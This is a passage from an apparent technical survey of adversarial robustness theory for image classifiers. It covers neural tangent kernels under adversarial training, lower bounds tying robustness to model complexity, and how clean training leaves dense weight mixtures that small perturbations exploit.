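Multiplying a kernel by a constant doesn't change this distance. In both clean and adversarial training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. In adversarial training it rotated further and settled after only a few epochs (passes through the training data), and its size also stopped growing early. In clean training the kernel kept growing until it was orders of magnitude larger than the adversarial one.

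The largest eigenvalues also took up a greater share of the adversarial kernel. Since the leading eigenvectors had been the most robust in the fixed kernels, this suggests that adversarial training makes the network rely more on robust features. But the evidence is indirect, because the leading eigenvectors changed during training.

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) tested the learned kernels more directly in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*. They too found that adversarial training quickly leads to a different kernel from clean training. They then froze the kernel and trained a new classifier on top of it. When the kernel came from adversarial training, the new classifier was robust even if it was trained only on unperturbed data. Adversarial training on top of a frozen kernel reached 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent attacks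 at ℓ∞ radius 4/255.

This result fits the calculation for sparse data, in which a kernel with well-aligned neurons contains the thresholded classifier. In both cases the model is linear in its coefficients, but its features come from training. The experiment goes further than the calculation, because the learned kernel must also have made robust solutions easier to reach, since a kernel can contain a robust classifier that clean training does not find.

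Feature learning on clean data doesn't necessarily make kernels more robust. Yadav and colleagues also tested recursive feature machines, kernel models that learn which directions in the input matter. After each round of fitting, such a model computes the gradient of its output at every training input and gives more weight to directions in which the output changes strongly. On the house numbers, this raised the accuracy of a Gaussian kernel by 20 percentage points and made it the best model under attack. On KMNIST and QMNIST, the original kernels were more robust than those with learned features, and for the Laplace kernel, further rounds of feature learning reduced robustness.

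Later work has returned to kernels that stay fixed throughout adversarial training. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, proved that a linearised model closely approximates a sufficiently wide network during adversarial training. For the squared loss, they derived the course of training explicitly. If training continues long enough, the network approaches the one that clean training would have produced, and the benefit of adversarial training disappears. This could explain robust overfitting, the tendency of networks to become less robust when adversarial training goes on too long.

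Fu and Wang used the theory to design an adversarial training method for infinitely wide networks. In their experiments on real datasets, the resulting networks had robustness comparable to that of adversarially trained finite-width networks. The kernel's features stayed fixed, so some of the robustness that adversarial training achieves does not require feature learning.

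## Other lower bounds that link robustness to model complexity

The bound for the neural tangent kernel covers one set of features and one kind of data. Other researchers have looked for limits that depend on coarser properties of a model, such as its degree, its number of weights or its running time. Their results apply to many more kinds of data but are hard to compare, because several measure robustness by something other than robust error.

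### Linear and quadratic classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived limits on robustness from simple averages of the data. Their measure is the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that no input is longer than B. Every linear classifier that doesn't give all inputs the same answer then satisfies

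average distance ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂ + 4B · (clean error)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two classes.

The proof starts from the distance between x and the boundary of f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, which is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. If the classifier makes no mistakes, |f(x)| equals y·f(x). Averaging y·f(x) over two equally common classes cancels the intercept and leaves ⟨w, ½(μ₊ − μ₋)⟩, which is at most ‖w‖₂ times half the distance between the means. On a misclassified input, |f(x)| exceeds y·f(x) by 2|f(x)|, which is at most 4B‖w‖₂, and this gives the second term.

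A small average distance to the decision boundary forces a large robust error, even though the average ignores the true labels. By Markov's inequality, at least 90% of inputs are no farther from the boundary than ten times the average distance, and an attacker with a slightly larger radius can make the classifier wrong on all of them. On the sparse coding data, the class means are about 1/√d apart, so for perfectly accurate linear classifiers this bound gives the same order of radius as the direct argument.

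Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the bound with square images of d pixels. Each image in the first class contains one vertical line, and each in the second contains one horizontal line. Pixels on the line have the value 1 and all others are 0. They then add a small number a to every pixel in the first class and subtract it from every pixel in the second.

A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness:

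f(x) = (1/√d) · (sum of the pixels) − 1.

The classifier outputs √d·a for vertical lines and −√d·a for horizontal ones. Its weights have length 1, so every image is √d·a from the boundary. For 5 × 5 images with a = 0.02, this distance is 0.1, while the line itself has length √5, or about 2.2. Changing every pixel by 0.02 is enough to reverse the answer. No accurate linear classifier can do better, because the class means differ by 2a in each pixel and half the distance between them is √d·a.

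Quadratic classifiers can detect the direction of the line. For f(x) = xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix with both positive and negative eigenvalues, the corresponding bound is

average distance ≤ 2√( c · ( ½‖C₊ − C₋‖* + 2B² · (clean error) ) ).

Here C₊ and C₋ are the averages of xxᵀ in the two classes, ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and c limits how much the largest positive and largest negative eigenvalues of A may differ in size. (B² replaces the paper's B because xᵀAx grows with the square of the input's length.) Two classes can have almost the same mean and still differ greatly in these second moments.

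For 2 × 2 images, with the pixels numbered down the columns, a suitable classifier is

f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃).

It outputs 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones, whatever the value of a. To reverse the answer, an attacker must reduce one of the two factors from size 1 to 0, which takes a perturbation of length 1/√2, or about 0.71. With a = 0.05, the brightness classifier withstands perturbations only up to length 0.1. The quadratic bound is about 2.2 here, so it is far from tight.

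One could object that a classifier that relies on brightness is right to change its answer when the brightness changes, because brightness is a good cue in these images. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) gives a precise way to separate such justified changes from errors. It calls an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer but not the score that determines the true label. If the true score is ⟨w*, x⟩, a consistent attack must be orthogonal to w*, so a linear classifier whose weights are exactly w* has no consistent attacks.

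The same objection applies to the sparse data, because the attack on the ideal linear classifier changes ⟨w*, z⟩ if one extends that formula to perturbed inputs. Robust error keeps the original label, which seems the better choice here because the thresholded classifier can still recover that label from the perturbed input.

Fawzi and colleagues also compared classifiers on real images of handwritten 4s and 5s, scaled to length 1. A linear support vector machine had a test error of 7.0%, and the perturbations found to change its output had an average size of 0.08. With a quadratic kernel the error was 1% and the average size 0.19, and with a cubic kernel they were 0.6% and 0.24. The most robust model used a Gaussian kernel with a short length scale and had an average of 0.32. The nearest training image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average. The search could miss the smallest perturbation,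 so the true averages may be lower.

### Tasks that defeat simple classifiers

A small distance between class means does not show whether a robust classifier exists. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed tasks where a robust classifier exists but no simple classifier is robust.

In the first task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the d entries of the input independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are linear, with no intercept.

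Summing the entries gives an accurate linear classifier when d is large. For d = 40,000, the sum favours the correct label by 800 on average, with a standard deviation of about 200, so the classifier misclassifies about 3 inputs in 100,000. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius ½ can shift the sum by 20,000. Rounding each entry to +1 or −1 before summing undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, so the rounded classifier's robust error equals its clean error.

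To see why every linear classifier fails, let w be its weights and τ the ℓ∞ radius. The classifier withstands the attack only if

y⟨w, x⟩ > τ‖w‖₁.

The average of y·xᵢ is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so the left-hand side has an average of at most 0.02‖w‖₁. (Nakkiran's proof has 0.01, a slip that affects only the constants.) If τ is above 0.02, the classifier is therefore right under attack only when y⟨w, x⟩ exceeds its average by at least (τ − 0.02)‖w‖₁. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its average, gives

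robust error ≥ 1 − exp( −(τ − 0.02)² ‖w‖₁² / (2‖w‖₂²) ).

Since ‖w‖₁ is never smaller than ‖w‖₂, the robust error is at least 1 − exp(−(τ − 0.02)²/2). At radius ½ this bound is only about 11%. It is much stronger for classifiers that spread their weight over many entries, which a classifier must do to be accurate. A classifier that uses a single entry has an error of 49% both with and without the attack.

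A classifier that adds up s of the entries has clean error at least 0.49^s and is right under attack with probability at most e^(−cs), where c depends only on τ. Increasing s lowers both bounds, which creates a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. This trade-off comes from the restriction to linear classifiers, since the rounded classifier avoids it.

Nakkiran's second task shows that robustness can require more than a very simple operation like rounding. Let g map a string of bits z to a single bit, and suppose that any program that predicts g(z) noticeably better than guessing takes exponential time. A randomly chosen g has this property with constant probability. The input is (τ·g(z), z) and the label is g(z).

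The first entry reveals the label, so a linear classifier can achieve zero clean error. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius τ can set that entry to zero. A fast, robust classifier could then compute g(z) quickly from (0, z), which is impossible, so every fast classifier has a robust error close to one half. For τ below ½, a slow classifier can achieve zero robust error by ignoring the first entry, rounding the others to recover z, and computing g(z).

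Both tasks are artificial, and they show only that robustness can require more complexity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) provides some evidence from real images. More complex models tended to be more robust to gradient-based attacks, but simpler models could be more robust to an attack that uses only the model's output scores. So some of the apparent advantage of complexity may come from gradients that are less useful to an attacker.

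### Exponential size on separated data

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea to ReLU networks in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They proved that a network may need exponentially many weights in d to achieve low robust error, even if a linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly and all inputs with different labels are far apart.

Suppose that inputs with different labels must be at least 2ε apart in ℓ∞, and let q be the integer part of 1/(2ε). Let q^(d−1) points form a regular grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, each with an arbitrary label of +1 or −1. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ for points labelled +1 and slightly below ½ for points labelled −1. A linear classifier can separate the two classes using only the last coordinate.

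The attacker's radius is a fixed fraction of ε, and the offset in the last coordinate can be smaller than this radius. The attacker can then move that coordinate to exactly ½, so the network can classify the point only by its position on the grid. To remain correct, the network must have stored the labels of nearly all the grid points.

The rest of the proof is a counting argument. There are 2^(q^(d−1)) ways to label the grid. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of points on which it can produce every possible labelling, and for ReLU networks it grows only polynomially with the number of weights. A network of moderate size can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the labellings, even if it is allowed to mislabel a tenth of the points. So for some labelling, every network with fewer than about (2ε)^(−(d−1)/6) weights has robust error above a fixed constant. With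 d = 784 and 2ε = 0.1, this is about 10^130 weights.

The argument uses only the VC dimension, so it also applies to NTK models with polynomially many coefficients. Unlike Theorem G.1, it doesn't separate networks from kernels, since both fail. It also depends on an essentially random labelling of the grid. Real labels have far more structure, as do labels in the sparse coding model, where a network with four ReLUs per hidden direction is robust.

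Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power explains why robust networks do much worse on new images than on their training images. Their theorem shows that this explanation is possible, but it gives no reason to think that natural images resemble the hard case.

Robust networks can be smaller if the data have few degrees of freedom. Suppose all inputs lie on a smooth curved surface, or manifold, whose intrinsic dimension s is much smaller than d. For manifolds with a sufficiently simple description, Li and colleagues constructed robust networks with about (√d/((1 − c)ε))^O(s log d) weights, where cε is the attacker's ℓ∞ radius. The exponent grows with s and only logarithmically with d. However, their definition of robustness requires the attacker to stay on the manifold, so the result doesn't cover ordinary perturbations of an image's pixels, which usually leave it.

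They also proved a lower bound exponential in s, of order (2ε√(d/s))^(−s/2). This bound is restrictive only if 2ε√(d/s) is well below 1. Handwritten digits have 784 pixels (d), and Li and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 for their intrinsic dimension (s). With ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 2 weights, so the bound is not restrictive at this separation.

### How many parameters robust memorisation needs

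Fitting a finite training set robustly takes far fewer weights. Li and colleagues showed that a ReLU network with about Nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, can classify N well-separated examples correctly under every perturbation up to a certain radius. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) shows how the number of weights needed depends on that radius.

The ratio ρ, between 0 and 1, is the ℓ2 radius divided by half the smallest distance between two training inputs with different labels. At ρ = 1, the regions around the closest such pair touch. Without any robustness requirement, about √N parameters are enough to memorise N examples. The table gives the number that suffices with robustness, leaving out constants, logarithms and an additional term of order d.

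| Ratio ρ | Sufficient number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2) |
| From there to 1 | N · d² · ρ⁴ |

In the middle range, the network may fail on an arbitrarily small fraction of each region. Earlier results were less precise. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2024 construction by Lijia Yu and colleagues used about Nd² parameters at every ratio. In 2025, Amitsour Egosi and colleagues showed that a width of order log N is enough for ratios up to 1/√d.

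Robustness requires no extra model complexity in the first row, but that row covers only very small perturbations. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, ρ would have to be below about 10^(−7).

Kim and colleagues also proved that the first layer must have at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) neurons for some datasets. In their example, the origin has one label, and the d points with one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0 have the other. A first layer with m neurons multiplies the input by a matrix W with m rows, so moving the input in a direction that W maps to zero doesn't change the layer's output. These directions form a subspace of dimension at least d − m, and one of the d points must be within √(m/d) of it. If ρ is larger than √(m/d), an attacker can perturb that point and the origin so that their difference lies in the subspace. The first layer then gives the same output for both, so the network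 misclassifies one of them. Avoiding this requires m ≥ ρ²d. With d = 784 and ρ = 0.5, the first layer needs at least 196 neurons.

A large gap remains between the number of parameters shown to be necessary and the number shown to be sufficient. When ρ is a constant such as 0.5 and N is larger than d, the best lower bound is of order d² + √N parameters, while the construction uses about Nd². Neither result bounds the robust error on new inputs.

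### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a model's output and the ℓ2 length of the change in its input. They proved that a model with P parameters can fit N noisy d-dimensional examples with a small Lipschitz constant only if P is at least about Nd. Without the limit on the Lipschitz constant, about N parameters are generally enough.

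Suppose that the labels contain random noise with variance σ², and that the model fits the training data better than the noise should allow, with an average squared error of at most σ² − ε. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

Lip(f) ≥ constant · (ε/σ) · √(Nd/P).

This holds at once for every model in a class whose parameters are at most polynomially large and affect the output smoothly. The inputs have length about 1 and must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that the output of any function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its average by much more than L/√d, where d is the input dimension. High-dimensional Gaussian inputs and points drawn uniformly from a sphere both have this property.

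The proof idea is clearest when the labels are random signs and the fit is exact. The average output of a fixed function f with Lipschitz constant L is at least 1 away from +1 or from −1. By isoperimetry, f outputs the more distant of these two values with probability at most about e^(−d/L²). Roughly half of the N examples have that value as their label, so f fits all of them with probability at most about e^(−Nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. A class with P bounded parameters contains only about e^P noticeably different functions, so it is very unlikely that any of them fits the data unless P is at least about Nd/L².

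The MNIST digits, for example, have N = 60,000 training images and d = 784 pixels per image, so Nd is about 47 million. With P = 1 million parameters, √(Nd/P) is about 6.9. Bubeck and Sellke argue that d should be the data's effective dimension, and for values between 15 and 150 the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison between these results and their law highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured robust error under ℓ∞ attacks.

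A large Lipschitz constant doesn't imply a large robust error, because the function may be steep only in small regions around noisy training examples, where few new inputs fall. The law of robustness also requires label noise. The sparse coding model has no label noise, and a robust network of fixed size exists for it no matter how many training examples one draws.

Later papers have relaxed the other assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to inputs without isoperimetry, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) treats inputs whose density has a concave logarithm. The limit on parameter size is harder to remove, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law.

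*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with m neurons that fits N randomly labelled points has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(N/m), up to the square root of a logarithm, whatever its weights. This agrees with the universal law, since such a network has about md parameters when the inputs have dimension d.

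Shmalo's proof uses the kinks of the function. Each ReLU neuron changes the slope abruptly along one hyperplane. Once neurons that share a hyperplane are merged, no other neuron changes the slope at most points of that hyperplane, so the jump in slope there equals the size of the merged neuron's weight. A function with Lipschitz constant L can't have a jump in slope larger than 2L. So even if a smooth network's original weights are very large, it can be rewritten with weights of moderate size, and the counting argument applies again.

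### Random features and even activations

The universal law gives a number of parameters that is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, compared two models with fixed features and found that only one benefits from greater width.

At a new input z, they measure a model's sensitivity,

S(z) = ‖z‖₂ · ‖∇f(z)‖₂,

where the gradient is with respect to the input. Outputs are of constant size, so to first order it takes a perturbation of about 1/S(z) times the input's length to change the answer. A model counts as robust if S(z) stays bounded as the problem grows.

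Bombari and colleagues studied a random-features model with features φ(⟨vⱼ, x⟩), where φ is a smooth activation function and the vectors vⱼ are random. Training chooses the smallest coefficients that fit the N examples exactly. They proved that the sensitivity is then at least a constant times N^(1/6), however many features there are. The proof requires noisy labels, far more features than examples or dimensions, and N somewhat below d^1.5. The growth is slow, since N^(1/6) is only 10 for a million examples. The universal law doesn't give this result, because its bound tends to zero as the number of features grows.

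The result also requires φ to have a non-zero average slope when its input is Gaussian. This average slope measures the linear part of φ. An even function, one with φ(−u) = φ(u), has an average slope of zero. In simulations, the even function φ(u) = u² gave much lower sensitivity than the hyperbolic tangent, and the sensitivity kept falling as the number of features increased.

For the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network with an even activation, Bombari and colleagues proved that the sensitivity is at most of order

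log m · √(Nd/P)

where m is half the number of neurons, P = 2md is the number of parameters, and N is at most of order m. This matches the universal law apart from the logarithm. The network starts with an output of exactly zero, because each neuron has a twin with the opposite sign. That removes the large random gradient that makes other lazily trained networks easy to attack.

The proof requires m to be at most of order d, the dimension. To keep the sensitivity bounded, m must also exceed the number of training examples N by a logarithmic factor. The guarantee therefore applies only when there are fewer training examples than dimensions, but common image datasets have many more examples than dimensions.

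This does not conflict with Theorem G.1, because an even activation makes the NTK's features even, and even functions misclassify half of the unperturbed sparse coding data.

Sensitivity describes the slope at one point, but robust error depends on every point an attacker can reach within the radius. A function can be flat at z and change sharply nearby. Sensitivity also ignores whether the answer is correct, so a constant function has a sensitivity of zero but is wrong half the time when the classes are equally common. Both theorems also concern only the solution that training on clean data selects. They don't rule out a better choice of coefficients for the same random features, whereas a lower bound on the robust error of the whole class would.

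### Limits on models, classifiers and algorithms

A lower bound for a class of models disappears once the class is rich enough. Shmalo's bound, for instance, no longer forces a large Lipschitz constant when a network has about as many neurons as training examples. Optimal-transport limits apply to every classifier, so a richer class does not avoid them. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to compute such limits for a given dataset, including for cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Bounds on efficient algorithms concern the time needed to find a good classifier. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) studies this for Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and classifiers for which, at every distance r, at most a fraction Kr of inputs lie within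 r of the boundary. Its algorithm finds a classifier that is nearly as robust as these and has a clean error at most ε above the best of them. When Kr is at most of order ε, the algorithm takes time d^(K²/ε²), up to logarithms in the exponent. A known lower bound for algorithms that use the data only through statistical averages has the same form even without the robustness requirement, so in this setting robustness adds little to the time needed for learning.

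## How ordinary training leaves a weak component in every neuron

According to *Feature Purification*, clean training misses the two-layer ReLU network's robust weights because gradient descent adds a weak, dense mixture of hidden directions to each neuron. Each useful neuron learns one hidden direction well but also picks up a little of nearly every other direction. This mixture hardly affects the output on clean inputs, but a small perturbation spread over all the hidden directions acts on the mixtures of many neurons at once.

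### The network and its training

With its output weights aᵢ and smoothing noise ρᵢ written out, the symmetric ReLU network is

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ [ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + ρᵢ − b) − ReLU(−⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + ρᵢ − b) ].

It has m = d^(1+c₀) neurons for a small constant c₀, slightly more than the number of hidden directions. The weights wᵢ start as independent Gaussian vectors whose entries have a tiny standard deviation σ₀. Gradient descent then minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) plus a regulariser,

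λ Σᵢ ( ‖wᵢ‖²/2 + ‖wᵢ‖³/3 ), with λ slightly above 1/d.

Several of these choices only make the proof easier. The ReLUs come in symmetric pairs, so f(−x) = −f(x), which matches the symmetry of the labels. The output weights aᵢ stay at 1, so training changes only the wᵢ. The ρᵢ are small Gaussian noise terms that smooth the ReLUs. Without them, the gradient would jump whenever an input crossed a neuron's threshold, and it would be harder to show that the gradient on a training set is close to its average over the distribution.

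The bias b is a more substantial choice, because it follows a fixed schedule instead of being set by gradient descent. It starts at about σ₀√(2 log d), rises by a fixed amount at every step and stops at k^−0.5001. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that neurons also become more selective when real networks train, which they measured in an image classifier. They write that their analysis extends to trained biases when the spike noise is large, but omit the proof. The schedule probably doesn't cause the vulnerability, since it gives the network roughly the threshold that a robust classifier needs.

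The proof also relies on the regulariser, whose cubic term keeps the weights bounded during very long training. The first term is ordinary weight decay. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the cubic term to weight decay combined with batch normalisation, a common method of rescaling a network's internal values.

### Neurons that start with a slight lead

At the start of training, a neuron's component along each hidden direction, ⟨wᵢ, Mⱼ⟩, is Gaussian with standard deviation σ₀. The largest of d such components is typically about σ₀√(2 log d), and the starting bias is slightly higher, so few neurons have a component above the bias. In those that do, a single coefficient of full size, |zⱼ| = 1, is usually enough to activate the neuron.

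If we ignore noise and the regulariser, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes this component by about

η · E[ y · ℓ′ · gateᵢ · zⱼ ].

Here gateᵢ is 1 when |⟨wᵢ, x⟩| exceeds the bias and 0 otherwise, apart from the smoothing. The factor ℓ′ = 1/(1 + e^(y·f(x))) is close to 0 when the network classifies x correctly by a large margin, and close to 1 when it misclassifies x by a large margin. Early in training the output is almost zero, so ℓ′ is about 1/2 on every input.

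Suppose the component along Mⱼ is above the bias. The coefficient zⱼ has full size with probability of order 1/d, and when it does, it opens the gate. It also changes ⟨w*, z⟩ by a constant, which makes one label noticeably more likely. The average in the formula is therefore of order 1/d and has the sign of w*ⱼ, so a component with that sign grows and one with the opposite sign shrinks.

If the component is below the bias, even a full-size coefficient rarely activates the neuron, and the component grows much more slowly. In the proof, the bias rises at one twentieth of the minimum growth rate of the leading components, so these components stay above the bias and the others fall further behind.

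Allen-Zhu and Li call a neuron "surely lucky" if it has exactly one leading component, with the right sign. They describe the process as winning a lottery ticket, because the random initialization determines which direction a neuron learns. When d is large enough, every hidden direction has at least one lucky neuron and at most about d^0.01 candidates. Most neurons have no leading component.

The initial lead is very small. With the paper's illustrative constants and d = 10,000, a lucky neuron's leading component must be above 4.31σ₀ and all the others below 4.30σ₀. The cosine between the neuron's starting weight and its hidden direction is only about 0.043. At this d, a network with d^1.01 neurons (about 11,000) would have lucky neurons for fewer than one direction in ten, so the guarantee needs a much larger d.

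The network's accuracy stays near 50% during this phase because all the weights are still tiny. But the gates soon depend little on the random initialization. The neural tangent kernel keeps its gates fixed, so it cannot describe even this early phase of training.

### How the dense mixture builds up

In the second phase, the weights become large enough to affect the network's outputs, and the loss falls. A lucky neuron's component along its own direction Mⱼ grows until even the smallest non-zero coefficient, 1/√k, opens the gate. From then on, the gate is open on almost exactly the inputs where zⱼ is non-zero.

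At the same time, gradient descent adds a little of the direction Mw* = Σⱼ w*ⱼMⱼ to each of these neurons. The negative gradient for neuron i is approximately

E[ y · ℓ′ · gateᵢ · Mz ].

Its inner product with Mw* is

E[ y · ℓ′ · gateᵢ · ⟨w*, z⟩ ] = E[ ℓ′ · gateᵢ · |⟨w*, z⟩| ].

The two sides are equal because y is the sign of ⟨w*, z⟩. None of the three factors on the right can be negative, so the average is positive and every step pushes the weight towards Mw*. Input noise adds an error of order at most k³/d², ignoring slowly growing factors. This is smaller than the main term, which is of order k/d for a lucky neuron.

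A rough calculation gives the size of the mixture in a neuron that has learned the hidden direction Mⱼ. For another hidden direction Mⱼ′, the product of the label and the coefficient zⱼ′ averages on the order of 1/d, but this affects the neuron only when its gate is open, which happens with probability on the order of k/d. Each step therefore adds about η·k/d² along Mⱼ′. It adds about η/d along Mⱼ, because the gate is open whenever zⱼ is non-zero.

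The regulariser removes a fraction of about ηλ, or η/d, of every component at each step. Growth and shrinkage balance when

component along Mⱼ ≈ (1/d) / (1/d) = 1

component along Mⱼ′ ≈ (k/d²) / (1/d) = k/d.

Each unwanted component is tiny, but there are d − 1 of them and their signs follow w*.

The mixture builds up because gradient descent depends only on how small steps change the average loss, and a small step towards Mw* reduces it even in a network that already filters out the noise. Overlap between the hidden directions is not the cause, since they are orthogonal. Nor is the mixture explained by Mw* being a good feature on its own, since a linear classifier that uses it fails when the input noise is large. *Feature Purification* adds that clean training would create the mixtures even if the neurons started as pure features, with wᵢ = Mᵢ.

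### What the theorems establish

Theorem 5.2 describes the weights after clean training. Each neuron has a set Nᵢ containing at most a constant number of hidden directions. The random start fixes this set, and

wᵢ = Σ_{j in Nᵢ} αᵢⱼ w*ⱼMⱼ + Σ_{j not in Nᵢ} βᵢⱼ w*ⱼMⱼ.

For some constant c of at most 0.001, every βᵢⱼ is smaller than d^c · k/d in absolute value, and the average of the βᵢⱼ over all neurons and directions is within a factor of d^c of k/d. At least a constant times d neurons have a single direction in Nᵢ, and αᵢⱼ for that direction is above d^(−c).

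If one ignores these factors and treats all the βᵢⱼ as equal, a lucky neuron has the form

wᵢ ≈ Θ(1)·Mⱼ + Σ_{j′ ≠ j} Θ(k/d)·w*ⱼ′Mⱼ′.

The first term is the pure feature and the sum is the dense mixture. The theorem is weaker than this formula because it fixes the size of the βᵢⱼ only on average, and some could be negative. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses the same form in discussing image classifiers, but describes k as the number of image classes, which is not what k means in the sparse coding model.

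Theorem 5.1 gives the consequences for the case k = d^0.36. It requires a number of training examples polynomial in d and covers every iteration from about d^1.01/η to d^(log d)/η. In this range:

- The weights have almost no correlation with their random starting values.
- The clean error is o(1).
- The robust error is 1 − o(1) for ℓ2 perturbations of any length τ ≥ k^−(0.5+10c), where c is a small constant.

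The perturbation in the last part is δ = −τ · y · Mw*/‖Mw*‖₂, which does not depend on the trained network.

The proof of clean accuracy compares the network with an ideal set of weights in which the lucky neurons are pure features. If we fix the gates as they are at some iteration and put in these ideal weights, the output is close to a multiple of ⟨w*, z⟩, so it almost always has the right sign. With fixed gates the loss is a convex function of the weights, so as long as the network's loss is well above that of the ideal weights, each step moves the network closer to them. This can't continue forever, so the network's average loss over many iterations must be small. The argument gives a small clean error for at least 99% of the iterations. Allen-Zhu and Li write that covering every iteration would take additional work, which they leave out.

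### Adding up the effect of an attack

Let v be the dense mixture in one neuron, with every coefficient equal to k/d times w*ⱼ′. On a clean input without noise,

⟨v, x⟩ ≈ (k/d) · ⟨w*, z⟩.

This is of order k/d, since the margin |⟨w*, z⟩| is typically of constant size. For a perturbation of length τ along Mw*,

⟨v, δ⟩ ≈ (k/d) · ‖w*‖₂ · τ,

which is of order τ·k/√d because ‖w*‖₂ is of order √d. Clean inputs have length about 1, so the mixture responds √d times more strongly to the perturbation, per unit of length, than to a clean input.

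About k directions are active in a typical input, so roughly k lucky neurons have open gates. The perturbation shifts all their outputs against the label. Leaving out constants and small powers of d, the totals are:

| Quantity | General size | At k = d^0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| One mixture's response to a clean input | k/d | d^−0.64 |
| All active mixtures' response to a clean input | k²/d | d^−0.28 |
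| One mixture's response to a dense perturbation | τk/√d | τ · d^−0.14 |
| All active mixtures' response to it | τk²/√d | τ · d^0.22 |
| Radius at which the total shift reaches 1 | √d/k² | d^−0.22 |

At the radius in the last row, the perturbation shifts each active neuron by only about 1/k, far below its threshold, so the attack works without switching neurons on or off. The perturbation has size 1/k² along any single hidden direction, so the k active pure features together shift the output by only about 1/k.

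This count agrees with Theorem E.1, the formal version of the attack. There the perturbation is Mw*/k², multiplied by a small power of d, and its length is of order √d/k². By Lemma E.2, the inner products ⟨wᵢ, Mw*⟩ over all the lucky neurons add up to about kd, or roughly k for each hidden direction. A perturbation of Mw*/k² thus shifts a typical active neuron by 1/k and the whole output by about 1. The extra power of d makes the shift larger than any output the network produces on clean inputs. (The statement of Theorem E.1 has one minus sign too many, which would push the output towards the correct label. The proof uses the right sign.)

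The thresholded classifier withstands perturbations up to about 1/√k, which is d^−0.18 at k = d^0.36. The trained network fails at a smaller perturbation, d^−0.22, so it is less robust than it could be. In general, √d/k² is smaller than 1/√k only if k is above d^(1/3), which is why Theorem E.1 requires k to be at least about that large.

The network still seems much more robust than a linear classifier, which fails at d^−0.5. *Feature Purification* does not prove this, because Theorem E.1 shows only where the network fails.

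### A numerical example with mixtures

The earlier example had d = 10,000 hidden directions, k = 25 active entries of size 0.2 and an input with margin 1. Suppose a hand-built network has one neuron per entry and a threshold of 0.1. Each neuron gives its own entry a weight of w*ⱼ, which is 1 or −1, and every other entry a weight of (k/d)·w*ⱼ′, which is 0.0025 or −0.0025.

On the unperturbed input, the pure features contribute 0.5 to the output and the mixtures add 0.06, both toward the correct label.

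If an attacker changes every entry by c in the harmful direction, each active neuron shifts by c through its own entry and by about 25c through the other 9,999. Together, the 25 active neurons shift the output by about 650c. The answer flips at c = 0.00086, which is a perturbation of length 0.086. Without the mixtures, the same kind of attack would need c = 0.02 and a length of 2, twice the length of the input.

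An ℓ2 attacker can do better against the pure network by changing only the 25 active entries, which takes a perturbation of length 0.1. The best attack on the network with mixtures has length about 0.068, so the mixtures do only moderate damage in ℓ2 at this size. The theory predicts this, since the ratio of 1/√k to √d/k² is k^1.5/√d, or 1.25 here. This ratio grows only as d^0.04 when k = d^0.36, although it approaches d^0.25 as k approaches √d. In ℓ∞ the damage is already severe, as the mixtures reduce the radius at which the network fails from 0.02 to 0.00086.

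### Why data, time and weight decay do not help

More training data does not remove the mixtures, because the sign argument that explains them uses the average gradient over the whole data distribution, not a particular sample. With enough examples, the gradient on the training set differs from that average by at most an inverse polynomial in d, so extra data only brings training closer to the process that creates the mixtures.

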